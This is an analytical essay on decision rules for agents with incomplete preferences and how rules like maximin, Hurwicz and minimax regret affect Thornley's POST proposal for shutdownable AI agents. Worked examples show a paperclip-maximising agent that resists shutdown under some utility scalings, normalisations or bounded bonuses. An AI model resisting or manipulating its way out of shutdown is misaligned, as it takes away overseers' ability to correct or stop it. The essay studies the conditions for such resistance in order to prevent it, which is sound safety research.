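# Maximin, Hurwicz and minimax regret rules for agents with incomplete preferences, and what they do to shutdown neutrality

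## Preference gaps, utility sets and the shutdown proposal

Decision theory usually deals with agents who have complete preferences, meaning that for any two options, they either prefer one or consider both equally good. An agent with incomplete preferences leaves some pairs unranked. For example, a person may have no preference between a career as an accountant and a career as a clown, without considering them equally good. Economists and philosophers often represent such an agent with a set of utility functions. Each function ranks every option, and the agent prefers one option to another only when every function assigns it higher utility.

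When the functions disagree, the agent still has to act, and decision theorists have proposed several rules for choosing. Under maximin, the agent ranks each option by the lowest expected utility that any function in the set gives it. The Hurwicz rule, named after the economist Leonid Hurwicz, uses a weighted average of the lowest and highest expected utilities. Under minimax regret, the agent picks the option whose largest shortfall from the best available option, under any function, is smallest. The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed a two-stage procedure in which the agent keeps only the options that are best under at least one function, then compares their worst outcomes.

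These rules are relevant to a proposal for artificial agents that people can safely switch off. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley (2025) proposes that developers train agents to have no preference about when they are shut down. Such an agent will sometimes be able to give something up to delay its shutdown. Whether it does depends partly on how it chooses between options that its preferences don't rank.

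### Gaps and indifference

An agent can lack a preference between two options in two ways. In *The Shutdown Problem*, an earlier statement of the proposal, Thornley uses small improvements to tell them apart. He calls anything the agent prefers to an option a sweetening of that option, and anything the agent likes less a souring.

An agent is indifferent between two options if it has no preference between them and every sweetening (improvement) or souring (worsening) of either option would create one. For example, most people are indifferent between two envelopes that each hold three dollar bills, and adding a bill to either envelope would make them prefer it. If the lack of preference remains after some sweetening or souring, it is a preference gap. Suppose you have no preference between working as an accountant and working as a clown at particular salaries. If the circus then offered a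 dollar more, you would probably still have no preference. An agent's preferences are incomplete exactly when it has at least one preference gap.

No single utility function can represent a preference gap. In Thornley's example, someone has no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, or between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, but prefers mint with chips to plain mint. If each flavour had one utility, pistachio would need the same utility as both mints, but the two mints would have different utilities. Someone can still have this pattern of preferences, and it is easy to observe if "preference" means a disposition to choose, as it does for Thornley. An agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X over Y, and lacks a preference if it would sometimes choose X and sometimes Y. A customer has a gap, then, if they sometimes choose pistachio over either mint and sometimes the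 reverse, but always choose mint with chips over plain mint.

A large enough sweetening or souring of one option usually closes a person's preference gap. For example, most accountants would join the circus for a billion dollars. Thornley calls such gaps local and contrasts them with global gaps, which no sweetening or souring can close. His proposal requires global gaps.

### The shutdown problem

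A trajectory is a possible life of an artificial agent, represented as a sequence of state-action pairs, one for each timestep. Its length is the number of timesteps before shutdown. A deployed agent can rarely choose a trajectory directly. Instead, its actions result in lotteries, which are probability distributions over trajectories.

The shutdown problem, described by Soares and colleagues in 2015, is to design an agent that pursues its goals competently and still lets people switch it off. These aims tend to conflict because an agent can achieve almost any goal more easily if it keeps running. Developers could try to train agents that always do what people want, or agents with a dependable aversion to resisting shutdown. Thornley thinks both approaches are worth trying but warns that both might fail, partly because the targets are complicated. For instance, an agent that avoids an early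 shutdown by manipulating the user is resisting shutdown, but one that avoids it by satisfying the user is not. He is looking for a simpler condition that could serve as a third line of defence.

Indifference about the time of shutdown is too fragile to secure shutdown neutrality, as Thornley shows with a short theorem. Suppose an agent that makes money prefers a long trajectory worth $2 to a long trajectory worth $1, as any useful agent of that type must. If the agent is indifferent between some short trajectory and the $1 trajectory, then the $2 trajectory is a sweetening of the $1 one, and the agent prefers it to the short one. If the agent is instead indifferent between the short trajectory and the $2 trajectory, it prefers the short one to the $1 one. An agent with complete preferences can therefore lack a preference between the short trajectory and at most one of the long ones, even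 if we add long trajectories worth $3, $4 and so on. Its preferences in all the other cases can give it a reason to prevent shutdown or to bring it about.

The theorem depends on completeness, so Thornley drops completeness. His condition is Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. It has two parts:

- The agent has a preference between many pairs of trajectories of the same length.
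- It has no preference between any two trajectories of different lengths.

POST allows an agent to have almost any preferences between trajectories of the same length. Thornley's examples are a misaligned agent that cares only about paperclips and a well-behaved one that cares about its user's bank balance, and both can satisfy POST. This is much of the proposal's appeal, because developers could keep the power to switch the agent off even if they got its goals wrong.

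### From POST to Neutrality

POST concerns trajectories, but the choices that matter for shutdown are between lotteries. In Thornley's main example, a paperclip-making agent knows that people want to shut it down. It can allow this or use one paperclip's worth of effort to resist. The trajectory has two possible lengths, short and long.

| Option | Short trajectory | Long trajectory | Expected paperclips |
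|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 paperclip, probability 0.9 | 3 paperclips, probability 0.1 | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 paperclips, probability 0.1 | 2 paperclips, probability 0.9 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises expected paperclips chooses Resist, even though Resist gives one paperclip fewer than Allow at each length. If the life is short, Allow gives 1 and Resist gives 0. If it is long, Allow gives 3 and Resist gives 2. Resist has the higher expected total only because it makes the long trajectory, which has more paperclips, more likely.

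Thornley's condition for cases like this is Neutrality. It applies to two lotteries that give positive probability to the same lengths. If the agent finds one lottery at least as good as the other at every length, and better at some length, it always chooses that lottery, whatever the probabilities of the lengths. A neutral agent therefore chooses Allow. A closely related condition in the earlier work is called Timestep Dominance, and the same numbers appear there in a choice between leaving a shutdown button alone and blocking it.

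Requiring both lotteries to cover the same lengths is not very restrictive if, as Thornley argues, a competent agent will always face lotteries of this sort. An agent that gave some length a probability of zero and updated its beliefs in the standard way could never raise that probability, whatever evidence it saw later. It might also accept a bet that would lose it everything if that length came about and gain it nothing otherwise.

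Thornley's argument from POST to Neutrality starts by extending POST to lotteries: the agent should have preferences only between lotteries that give positive probability to exactly the same trajectory lengths. For lotteries with no length in common, this follows from the principle that an agent prefers one lottery to another only if it prefers some possible result of the first to some possible result of the second. POST rules out any such preference between results of different lengths. Lotteries that share some lengths but not all need a further argument. Suppose there are three equally likely states of the world, and the agent prefers a lottery when it gives a better trajectory in two states and one of a different length in the third. Thornley lists six lotteries in which such an agent prefers each to the next and the last to the first. To avoid this cycle, the agent must give up those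 preferences.

The next step uses a principle called If Lack of Preference, Against Costly Shifts. In one example, a wheel in an ice cream shop decides your free flavour, and you have no preference between any of the flavours on it. The server offers to bias the wheel for a dollar. Thornley says you will decline, even if you would have to pay only when one particular flavour came up. Formally, the principle covers a lottery X that mixes X₁ to Xₙ, and a lottery Y that mixes Y₁ to Yₙ, with every probability strictly between 0 and 1. If the agent has no preference between any two of the Xs, finds each Xᵢ at least as good as the matching Yᵢ, and prefers at least one Xᵢ to its matching Yᵢ, then it prefers X to Y.

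We can now derive neutrality by dividing each lottery by length, so that X₁ is what X gives if the life has the shortest possible length, X₂ is what it gives at the next length, and so on. These parts have different lengths, so the agent has no preference between them. If X is at least as good as Y at each length and better at some, all the conditions of the principle hold, and the agent prefers X.

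The argument depends mostly on the principle about costly shifts, and Thornley gives two further reasons for it. First, if you would spin the wheel on a day when you could pick a flavour, it would be odd to bribe the man on a day when you had to spin. Second, training should remove such behaviour. An agent sent to fetch coffee may take either of two identical cups, but if it spends its user's money to make the left cup more likely, its trainers will give it less reward. The coffee case is convincing, but the cups are identical, so the user is indifferent between them. Thornley holds that the principle applies just as well where the lack of preference is a gap. That claim is much easier to doubt, since someone torn between two careers is not obviously foolish to pay a little for better odds of one of them.

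Thornley also considers the objection from decision theory that comparing options length by length resembles a known fallacy. James Joyce illustrates the fallacy with a protection racket, in which a shady character asks for $10 to look after your car. Whether you come back to an intact windscreen or a smashed one, you will wish you had kept the money. You should pay anyway, because paying makes a smashed windscreen less likely. Thornley replies that the case depends on your preferring an intact windscreen without the $10 to a smashed one with it. The paperclip agent has no matching preference for the long trajectory with 2 paperclips over the short one with 1.

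Thornley adds two conditions to Neutrality to get an agent that does not resist shutdown. The first is that resisting is almost always costly, because it uses time, energy or computing power that could have gone into paperclips. The second is that, when there are more than two options, the agent never chooses a lottery if it prefers another available one, and it chooses at random among those that remain. Together with Neutrality, these conditions imply that the agent allows shutdown wherever resisting is costly in the sense of Neutrality.

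Neutrality does not settle the choice when each lottery is better at a different length. For example, an agent that treats successful resistance as evidence of its own power may expect 10 paperclips at the second timestep instead of 2. Resist is then better in the long case and Allow in the short one. For such choices, Thornley derives a stronger condition, Neutrality+, under which the agent adds up the expected utilities at each length and ignores how probable each length is.

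### Utility sets

The formal study of incomplete preferences is older than the shutdown problem. In *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, Aumann (1962) built a parallel to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's expected utility theory that does not assume an agent can compare any two alternatives. Von Neumann and Morgenstern had allowed that one might doubt this assumption. They thought a theory without it would need utilities with many dimensions, and they left it undeveloped.

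The sort of utility function now named after Aumann works in one direction only. Whenever the agent prefers one lottery to another, the preferred lottery has the higher expected utility, but a higher expected utility does not guarantee a preference. A set of functions can do better, and recover the preferences completely. As Leonetti (2022), in *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries*, recounts, Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok worked out in 2004 when such a set exists. Writing U for the set and E for the expected value of a utility function under a lottery, the representation is:

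p is at least as good as q if and only if Eₚ[u] ≥ E_q[u] for every u in U.

The agent prefers p to q when every function gives p at least as high a value as q and at least one gives p a strictly higher value. If some functions give p the higher value and others give q the higher value, the agent has no preference between them, and typically there is a preference gap. Leonetti suggests reading the set as a person's uncertainty about their own future tastes, or as a group whose members each have a utility function. For a group, this is the familiar rule that a change is an improvement if it makes someone better off and nobody worse off.

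Leonetti proves that, with finitely or countably many outcomes, preferences over lotteries have a utility set exactly when they are reflexive (every lottery is at least as good as itself), transitive, continuous and satisfy Independence. They need not be complete. Continuity means that if each lottery in one sequence is at least as good as its counterpart in another, and both sequences converge, then the first sequence's limit is at least as good as the second's. Independence means that, for any lotteries p, q and r and any α strictly between 0 and 1, p is at least as good as q if and only if a lottery that gives p with probability α and r otherwise is at least as good as one that gives q with probability α and r otherwise.

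The set is unique only in a loose sense, because every unanimous verdict stays the same if we multiply any function by a positive number, add a constant to it, or include averages of the functions already in the set.

Unanimity also determines what the agent can reasonably choose from a menu. An available option is maximal if the agent prefers no other available option to it. *A Maximum Theorem for Incomplete Preferences* (Gorno and Rivello, 2020) gives the example of Ann, who buys quantities q₁ and q₂ of two goods and has two utility functions, q₁ + q₂ and q₁ + 2q₂. She has one unit of money, and the first good costs 1. If the second good costs 1.5, she can buy one unit of the first or two thirds of a unit of the second. Their utilities are 1 and 0.67 under the first function and 1 and 1.33 under the second, so Ann has no preference between them. If the price of the second good falls to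 1, she can buy a whole unit of it, which ties with a unit of the first under q₁ + q₂ and beats it by 2 to 1 under q₁ + 2q₂. She now prefers the second good, so the first is no longer maximal.

An agent with a set of utility functions can therefore have several maximal options and no preference among them. In *A strict expected multi-utility theorem*, Gorno (2017) shows that one can always build the set from Aumann's one-way functions, and uses them to describe the maximal options.

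### A utility set for Allow and Resist

Thornley does not give the paperclip agent a utility set, but one is easy to construct. Let the utility of a trajectory be its total number of paperclips, plus a bonus b if the trajectory is long. Let the set contain two such functions, with b = −4 and b = +4. They differ only in the value they give to a longer life in itself, so both rank trajectories of the same length by their paperclips, and the agent always prefers more paperclips at a given length.

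Under b = −4, the short trajectories in the example have utilities 1 and 0 and the long ones have −1 and −2, so each short trajectory beats each long one. Under b = +4, the short trajectories keep their utilities and the long ones have 7 and 6, so each long trajectory beats each short one. The agent therefore has no preference between any short trajectory and any long one. These are also preference gaps, because raising the worse short trajectory from 0 paperclips to 1 leaves it unranked against both long ones.

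A short trajectory and a long one are unranked only when their totals differ by less than 4 paperclips, and the largest difference in the example is 3. A long trajectory with 5 paperclips would tie with a short trajectory with 1 under b = −4 and beat it under b = +4, so the agent would prefer the long one. To satisfy POST in full, the set would have to contain a function for every value of b, however large or small. Two functions are enough for this example, and they keep the lowest and highest values in the set finite, which matters for any rule that uses those values.

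Allow has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (3 + b) = 1.2 + 0.1b. Resist has an expected utility of 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × (2 + b) = 1.8 + 0.9b.

| Utility function | Allow | Resist |
|---|---|---|
| b = −4 | 0.8 | −1.8 |
| b = +4 | 1.6 | 5.4 |

The first function ranks Allow above Resist and the second ranks Resist above Allow, so the agent has no preference between the two options and both are maximal. Yet Neutrality requires it to choose Allow. If it follows Thornley's rule of choosing at random among its maximal options, it will sometimes resist shutdown, which the proposal is meant to prevent.

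The result does not depend on the choice of ±4, since a set with every value of b also gives it. Resisting loses one paperclip at each length and moves 0.8 of the probability from short to long. The expected utility of Resist minus that of Allow is 0.6 + 0.8b, which is negative when b is below −0.75 and positive when it is above. A set with every value of b therefore contains some functions that favor Resist and others that favor Allow. The same is true for any two lotteries that differ in their probability of a long life, because a large enough bonus or penalty for length outweighs any difference in paperclips. An agent whose utility set satisfies POST in full thus has preferences between lotteries only when they give the same odds of each length. Resisting shutdown changes those odds, so under unanimity the agent has no preference between resisting and allowing it.

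The arithmetic also shows where the derivation of Neutrality is weak. Unanimity respects the principle about costly shifts when the agent is indifferent between the parts of a lottery, because every utility function then gives all the parts the same utility, and the agent gains nothing by giving something up to move probability among them. When the agent has preference gaps between the parts, each function may give them very different utilities. Under b = +4, the long trajectory from Allow is worth 6 more than the short one, so moving 0.8 of the probability is worth losing a paperclip. Similarly, if the ice cream customer has real gaps between flavours, some ranking of the flavours fits all of the customer's preferences and makes the bribe worthwhile, so those preferences alone don't explain refusing it every time.

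### Independence

If Allow and Resist are the only options, a set of utility functions in which every b is below −0.75 would make the neutral choice unanimous, but it would also build in a preference for short lives. No set can make the neutral choice unanimous in general, because unanimity always satisfies Independence and neutral agents violate it.

Unanimity satisfies independence because expected utility is linear in probabilities. Mixing p and q with the same lottery r, with positive probability α on the original, multiplies the difference between their expected utilities by α, which doesn't change its sign. This is true of every utility function in the set, so mixing preserves both unanimous verdicts and disagreements.

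Thornley gives an example of a neutral agent that breaks the condition. As before, the agent ranks lotteries over trajectories of the same length by their expected number of paperclips.

| Lottery | Short trajectory | Long trajectory |
|---|---|---|
| X | 1 paperclip, probability 0.8 | 6 paperclips, probability 0.2 |
| Y | 1 paperclip, probability 0.2 | 5 paperclips, probability 0.8 |
| Z | none | 1 paperclip, probability 1 |

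X and Y are equally good if the life is short, and X is better by one paperclip if it is long, so a neutral agent chooses X. Now suppose the agent gets Z if a fair coin lands tails and its chosen lottery if it lands heads. The two mixtures are still equally good if the life is short. The mixture with X has a 0.1 probability of a long life with 6 paperclips and a 0.5 probability of a long life with 1, which averages about 1.83 paperclips given a long life. The mixture with Y has a 0.4 probability of a long life with 5 paperclips and a 0.5 probability of a long life with 1, which averages about 2.78. The neutral agent now chooses the mixture with Y, so mixing both options with the same lottery has reversed its choice.

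The reversal comes from conditioning on length. Z always produces a long life with a single paperclip, so it lowers the average in the long case, and it lowers X's average more because X contributes so few long lives of its own. Under the ±4 utility set there is no reversal. X has expected utilities of 1.2 and 2.8, and Y has 1.0 and 7.4, so the agent has no preference between them. After the coin toss, the figures are −0.9 and 3.9 for X, and −1.0 and 6.2 for Y. The coin toss halves each difference, and the agent still has no preference.

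Thornley accepts the violation as part of the proposal. Because of it, no utility set can yield a neutral agent's choices between lotteries through unanimity alone. A utility set can represent the preference gaps between short and long trajectories, but the agent's refusal to sacrifice anything to change the time of shutdown has to come from how it chooses when the functions rank its options differently. For example, Allow scores 0.8 and 1.6 on the two functions and Resist scores −1.8 and 5.4, so the choice between them depends on the second criterion.

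## Putting the utility functions on a common scale

The utilities of Allow (0.8 and 1.6) and Resist (−1.8 and 5.4) depend on how we set up the example. We added the bonus b to long trajectories and left short ones at their paperclip totals. We could instead have subtracted b from the short trajectories and left the long ones alone. That would have added 4 to every utility under b = −4 and subtracted 4 from every utility under b = +4. Each function would still rank all the lotteries the same way, so the agent's preferences would be the same.

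| Scaling | Allow, b = −4 | Allow, b = +4 | Resist, b = −4 | Resist, b = +4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-zero | 0.8 | 1.6 | −1.8 | 5.4 |
| Long-zero | 4.8 | −2.4 | 2.2 | 1.4 |

The two utility functions agree on the value of every short trajectory under short-zero scaling, which is the original version, and on the value of every long trajectory under long-zero scaling. Unanimity gives the same result under both, but maximin chooses Allow under short-zero scaling and Resist under long-zero. Before an agent can use a rule like maximin, someone has to decide how the values of one function compare with those of another.

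### What each rule compares

We can multiply each utility function by its own positive number k and add its own constant c without changing any unanimous ranking, because unanimity depends only on how each function separately ranks the options.

Maximin is different, because one option's lowest value may come from one function and another option's from a different function. If every function has the same k and c, every option's lowest value changes in the same way, so the ranking stays the same. Different constants can change the ranking, as the two scalings show, and so can different multipliers. Suppose X has utilities of 1 and 3 under two functions, and Y has 2 and 2. Maximin ranks Y higher. If we multiply the first function by 4, X has 4 and 3, Y has 8 and 2, and maximin ranks X higher. Maximin therefore requires the functions to have a common zero and a common unit. The Hurwicz rule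 does too, since it combines the lowest values with the highest.

Minimax regret requires the utility functions to share a unit, but not a zero point. An option's shortfall is the difference between two values of the same function, so adding a constant to the function doesn't change the shortfall. Under both scalings, Resist falls 2.6 short of Allow when b = −4, and Allow falls 3.8 short of Resist when b = +4. The unit matters because the rule compares shortfalls across functions, and doubling a function doubles its shortfalls.

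| Rule | Needs a common zero | Needs a common unit |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | No | No |
| Maximin | Yes | Yes |
| Hurwicz | Yes | Yes |
| Minimax regret | No | Yes |

Comparability is rarely a problem in the theory of choice under ignorance, where these rules are standard. Denœux (2019), in *Decision-Making with Belief Functions*, illustrates them with an investor who chooses among stocks without knowing which of three economic scenarios will occur. One utility function covers all three scenarios, so the payoffs are already comparable. If they were not, we could add 100 to every payoff in the third scenario. The stock with the smallest maximum regret would stay the same, but the maximin choice would move from a stock with original payoffs of 37, 25 and 23 to one with original payoffs of 49, 70 and 2. In a utility set, utility functions take the place of scenarios, so something other than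 a shared utility function has to make their values comparable.

### Lessons from comparing people

Social choice theorists face the same problem when they combine different people's welfare into one ranking. Kenneth Arrow, who founded the modern field, used only each person's preference ordering and assumed that comparing welfare between people is meaningless. In 1970 Amartya Sen replaced the orderings with numerical welfare functions and classified the ways the numbers might be comparable.

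The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* sets out the main cases. If each person's welfare has a scale but can't be compared with anyone else's, we can multiply each welfare function by a different number and add a different constant. Under unit comparability the multiplier must be the same for everyone, and under full comparability the constant must be too. A rule is usable under one of these assumptions if none of the permitted changes affects its ranking. Adding up everyone's welfare requires comparable units. Maximin requires comparable levels. For people's welfare, this is a weaker requirement than full comparability, because we may apply any increasing function to the numbers if we use the same one for everyone. With lotteries the two requirements are the same, because only multiplying and adding a constant preserve a function's ranking by expected utility, so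 functions with comparable levels must share both the multiplier and the constant.

d'Aspremont and Gevers (2002), in *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability*, note that the welfare functions can represent several objectives in a decision instead of several people. An agent with several utility functions is a similar case. The paper also describes a preparatory stage, in which the evaluator picks comparable versions of the functions before applying any rule. Other people may reasonably disagree with the evaluator's choice. In the shutdown example, this choice alone can determine whether the agent resists.

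Sen proved that it is hard to do without comparisons. With at least three options and no comparability, no method can do all of the following for every possible set of welfare functions:

- rank the options completely and transitively
- respect unanimous preferences
- rank each pair of options by their own values alone
- avoid giving one person the last word on every disagreement.

The theorem concerns methods that must work for any welfare functions, so it does not rule out a method tailored to one fixed set of utility functions. It does suggest that an agent that fills its preference gaps by a general rule has three options: defer to a single function, compare values across functions, or let its ranking of two options depend on other options.

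### Running every function from 0 to 1

The most familiar way to build a common scale is range normalisation, which uses other options to set the scale. It gives the best outcome in a list a utility of 1 under every function and the worst a utility of 0. In *Concepts for Decision Making under Severe Uncertainty*, Jansen, Schollmeyer and Augustin (2018) apply it to agents with incomplete preferences. They start with all the utility functions that fit an agent's preferences and keep only those that run from 0 to 1, to avoid comparing functions that measure utility on different scales. They then define versions of maximin and the Hurwicz rule over the remaining functions.

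Suppose the list contains the four trajectories in the paperclip example. Under b = −4 and short-zero scaling, their utilities run from −2 to 1, so we add 2 to each and divide by 3. Under b = +4 they run from 0 to 7, so we divide by 7. Allow then has a utility of 0.933 under b = −4 and 0.229 under b = +4, and Resist has 0.067 and 0.771. Long-zero scaling gives the same figures, because the normalisation removes any constant we added. Maximin chooses Allow because its lowest utility, 0.229, is higher than Resist's, 0.067.

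Adding a long trajectory with no paperclips to the list as a fifth outcome changes the agent's decision about shutdown, even though neither Allow nor Resist can lead to that trajectory. Under b = −4, its utility is −4, which makes it the new worst outcome. The range grows from 3 to 5, which gives Allow 0.96 and Resist 0.44. Under b = +4, its utility is 4, well inside the old range, so nothing changes. The lowest value for Allow is still 0.229, but the lowest for Resist is now 0.44, so maximin chooses Resist.

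Arrow made a similar objection to adding up range-normalised utilities. As d'Aspremont and Gevers report it, adding an alternative that everyone considers worst can change which alternatives rank highest. They reply that the objection loses its force if the list already includes the worst outcome imaginable for each person. This only partly helps here, because each of the agent's functions has a worst outcome (a life with no paperclips and the less favoured length), but neither has a best outcome unless something limits how many paperclips the agent can make.

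We could avoid relying on unavailable outcomes by normalising each function over only the two options on the menu. The better option under each function then gets 1 and the worse gets 0, so Allow has utilities of 1 and 0 and Resist has 0 and 1. Their lowest values, highest values and largest shortfalls are all equal, so none of the three rules favours either option. The same happens whenever two functions rank two options in opposite orders. This normalisation reproduces the preference gap, because if we add a paperclip to Allow at each length, the new version still ties with Resist, even though the agent prefers it to the old version.

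### Giving each function an equal say

Philosophers have studied these choices in work on moral uncertainty. Someone who is unsure which moral theory is true might choose the option with the highest expected value across theories, weighting each theory by their confidence in it. This method needs a common unit for the theories, but not a common zero, because only differences in value between options affect the choice. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, judge ways of setting the unit by whether they give equal influence to theories held with equal confidence.

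MacAskill and colleagues distinguish narrow methods, which rescale each theory's utilities using only the options on the current menu, from broad methods, which use all the options a person might face. They prefer broad methods, partly because narrow ones can lead someone to choose A over B, B over C and C over A. Narrow methods also treat every decision as equally important according to every theory, whereas telling a lie may matter a great deal to a Kantian and very little to a utilitarian. But broad methods need a weight for every possible option. MacAskill and colleagues suggest using the person's initial probability of facing each one, and admit that this would often be hard to apply.

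They reject range normalisation because it ignores everything between the best and worst options. In their example, Sophie has 1% confidence in an absolute ban on lying and 99% in a form of utilitarianism whose scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. She could save her family from a murderer at the door by lying. Almost every option under the absolutist theory is near the top or bottom of its range, so after range normalisation the lie counts as heavily as ten billion lives of agony do for the utilitarian, and Sophie must tell the truth.

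Their preferred method gives every theory the same variance across options. The main argument for it treats a theory's values for n options as the coordinates of a point in n-dimensional space. The point's distance from the nearest theory that values all options equally is proportional to the theory's standard deviation. A theory that values all options equally has no influence on the choice, so theories with equal variance are equally far from having no influence. But the argument assumes Euclidean distance. If we measure distance by the largest difference in any one coordinate, the same argument supports range normalisation.

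We can apply their method to the four trajectories by weighting them equally and setting the average of each utility function to zero. Allow then has utilities of 1.16 and −0.62, and Resist has −1.16 and 0.62, so maximin chooses Allow. The rule used by MacAskill and colleagues doesn't need a common zero, but maximin's choice can depend on where we set it. If we keep the same units but set the long trajectory with 2 paperclips to zero, Allow has utilities of 2.50 and −1.45, Resist has 0.18 and −0.20, and maximin chooses Resist.

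Gustafsson argues in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that variance normalisation can also recommend a series of choices that is worse than the opposite choices according to every theory the person has any confidence in. An agent with a utility set that chose this way would end up with an outcome that every function in the set ranks below one it could have had. Other normalisations share the sensitivity to unavailable outcomes. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a LessWrong post by one of MacAskill's collaborators, notes that every normalisation that respects unanimity depends on irrelevant alternatives, unless it makes one function a dictator.

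### Reference points in reward learning

Researchers who design reward functions for robots have met the problem of the missing zero in practice. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) describes a designer who writes a reward function for grass, dirt and a target location but forgets about lava. The robot treats the written function as evidence of what the designer wants and infers a probability distribution over possible reward functions. It then samples functions from this distribution and picks the route whose lowest reward across the sample is highest. In simulations, this robot went onto lava less often than one that took the written reward literally.

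The reward for a route in their model is a weighted sum of its features, such as the amount of grass it crosses. Shifting all the features by a constant does not change which route has the highest expected reward, but it can change which has the best worst case. If the robot has two actions and we subtract the second action's features from both, the second is worth zero under every reward function. A maximin robot then takes the second action unless every function favours the first.

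The shutdown example works the same way. If we set Allow to zero under both functions, Resist is worth −2.6 and 3.8, so maximin chooses Allow. If we set Resist to zero, Allow is worth 2.6 and −3.8, so maximin chooses Resist. When there are two options and the functions rank them differently, maximin always chooses the one set to zero.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three reference points:

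- **The initial state.** The robot tends to stay where it is when it is very unsure about the rewards.
- **Average features from training.** The robot falls back on routes like those it would have taken in training.
- **Other possible routes.** The robot subtracts a quantity that roughly reflects how much reward is available under each function.

The training average did best in a preliminary comparison. They suggest this was because the test maps resembled the training maps, and they expect the best choice to vary by situation. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023), which builds on their work, lists both worst-case planning and comparison with baseline features as ways to make a robot cautious.

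Making Allow the reference point would lead an agent using maximin to allow shutdown whenever its utility functions disagreed. However, the agent would have to identify which of its options count as allowing shutdown, and Thornley proposed POST partly to avoid such complicated targets. A reference point also does not fix the unit of each utility function, which matters when the agent has to rank several ways to resist.

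### Bonuses without limit

Thornley sees no reason to think that incompleteness has a maximum size. But a set of utility functions that fully satisfies POST needs arbitrarily large bonuses and penalties for trajectory length, at least if utility increases steadily with the number of paperclips and that number has no limit.

Maximin then stops working. Under short-zero scaling, Allow is worth 1.2 + 0.1b, which falls without limit as b becomes more negative. Any lottery that might result in a long trajectory likewise has a worst-case value of minus infinity. Under long-zero scaling, any lottery that might result in a short trajectory has that worst-case value too. On Thornley's account, a competent agent's options can all result in the same trajectory lengths. Where both lengths are possible, maximin therefore treats all the options as equal, even if one is just a copy of another with fewer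 paperclips. The other two rules also fail. The Hurwicz rule would have to add minus infinity to plus infinity, and minimax regret can't separate Allow from Resist because their largest shortfalls are both infinite.

Range normalisation over a finite list keeps the values between 0 and 1, but each paperclip counts for less as the bonus grows. With the four trajectories, one paperclip is worth 1/7 when b = 4 and 1/1000 when b = 997. A lottery's value is close to its probability of a long life when the bonus is very large, and close to its probability of a short life when the penalty is very large. Jansen and colleagues can prevent this by excluding any utility function under which a preferred option is better by less than some minimum, which they interpret as the smallest difference the decision-maker can notice. With a minimum of 0.1, b would have to lie between −11 and 7 in the four-trajectory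 example.

Any such limit makes the worst-case values finite, but it may also remove some of the agent's preferential gaps. If b can be no lower than −B, the agent prefers a long trajectory to a short one whenever the long one has more than B extra paperclips. This can lead it to resist shutdown. Suppose b = ±4 and the odds are the same as before, but the long trajectories have 20 paperclips under Allow and 19 under Resist. Allow is then worth 2.5 when b = −4 and 3.3 when b = 4, while Resist is worth 13.5 and 20.7. Resist scores higher on both functions, so the agent prefers it without using a rule for cases where the functions disagree.

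If the agent could only ever make a limited number of paperclips, developers could set B above that limit and keep every gap between short and long trajectories. The bonuses would then far outweigh the paperclips. With B at one million and short-zero scaling, the lowest values of Allow and Resist are about −100,000 and −900,000, so the paperclip the agent loses by resisting makes almost no difference.

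Another solution is to limit utility instead of the number of paperclips. For example, if n paperclips are worth 1 − 1/2ⁿ, their utility never reaches 1. Bonuses of ±1 are then enough to rank every long trajectory above or below every short one, however many paperclips each has. This preserves all the gaps and keeps all the values finite. However, it changes the agent's goals, because each further paperclip is worth half as much as the one before. Even when it cannot affect the time of shutdown, the agent would prefer 2 paperclips for certain to a 50% chance of a million.

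## The worst-case rule

Maximin scores each lottery p by its lowest expected utility in the utility set U:

V(p) = the minimum of Eₚ[u] over all u in U.

The agent chooses the option with the highest score. If the scores are finite, any two lotteries either tie or one scores higher, so the ranking is complete. A tie under maximin is indifference rather than a preference gap, because anything that scores higher than one of the tied options also scores higher than the other.

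Maximin never reverses a unanimous ranking. Suppose every function gives p at least as much expected utility as q. The function that gives p its lowest value gives q that value or less, so q's lowest value can't be higher than p's. At worst, maximin turns a preference into a tie. For example, an option with utilities of 1 and 3 ties with one that has 1 and 2, although the agent prefers the first by unanimity. An agent can avoid this by discarding all non-maximal options before applying the rule.

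Denœux calls maximin Wald's criterion, after the statistician Abraham Wald. It is one of many ways to complete a ranking, and it looks unusually pessimistic. Two theorems derive it from a simpler attitude, in which the agent keeps the preferences it already has and chooses the safer option where it has none.

### Caution about probabilities

*Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model* (Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2010) considers someone who knows what she wants but not how likely each state of the world is. She has one utility function and a set of probability distributions over the states. Each option gives her a lottery in each state.

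She has two rankings of these options. The first contains only the preferences that she could convince other people are right. It is incomplete and follows a unanimity rule, under which one option is at least as good as another if its expected utility is at least as high under every distribution in the set. The second ranking describes what she will choose. It is complete because she has to choose something, and it only has to pass the weaker test that nobody should be able to convince her she is wrong.

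Two conditions link the rankings. Consistency requires the complete ranking to preserve every comparison in the incomplete one. Default to Certainty concerns constant options, which give the same lottery in every state. If the incomplete ranking does not rank an uncertain option at least as high as a constant one, the complete ranking must rank the constant option strictly higher.

Gilboa and colleagues prove that, given some standard assumptions, these conditions hold exactly when the complete ranking is maximin over the same set of distributions. For the proof, take an uncertain option f, and let r be the utility of a constant option that the complete ranking treats as equally good. If any distribution gave f an expected utility below r, the constant option would rank above f by Default to Certainty. So r is no higher than f's lowest expected utility. If r were below that lowest value,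 some slightly better constant option would still be no better than f under any distribution. By Consistency, f would then rank at least as high as this better option, and so above the original one. Therefore r must equal f's lowest expected utility.

Consistency is hard to object to, but Default to Certainty is much more demanding. It ranks a certain outcome above an uncertain option if even one distribution in the set favours the certain outcome. Gilboa and colleagues also call a slightly weaker condition, Caution, much more demanding than Consistency. Caution allows the two options to tie. They mention the common complaint that judging an option by its worst case is unreasonable, and suggest that someone who agrees could drop Caution and apply maximin to only some of the distributions. If the complete ranking also had to satisfy Independence, only one distribution would remain, and the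 person would be an ordinary expected utility maximiser.

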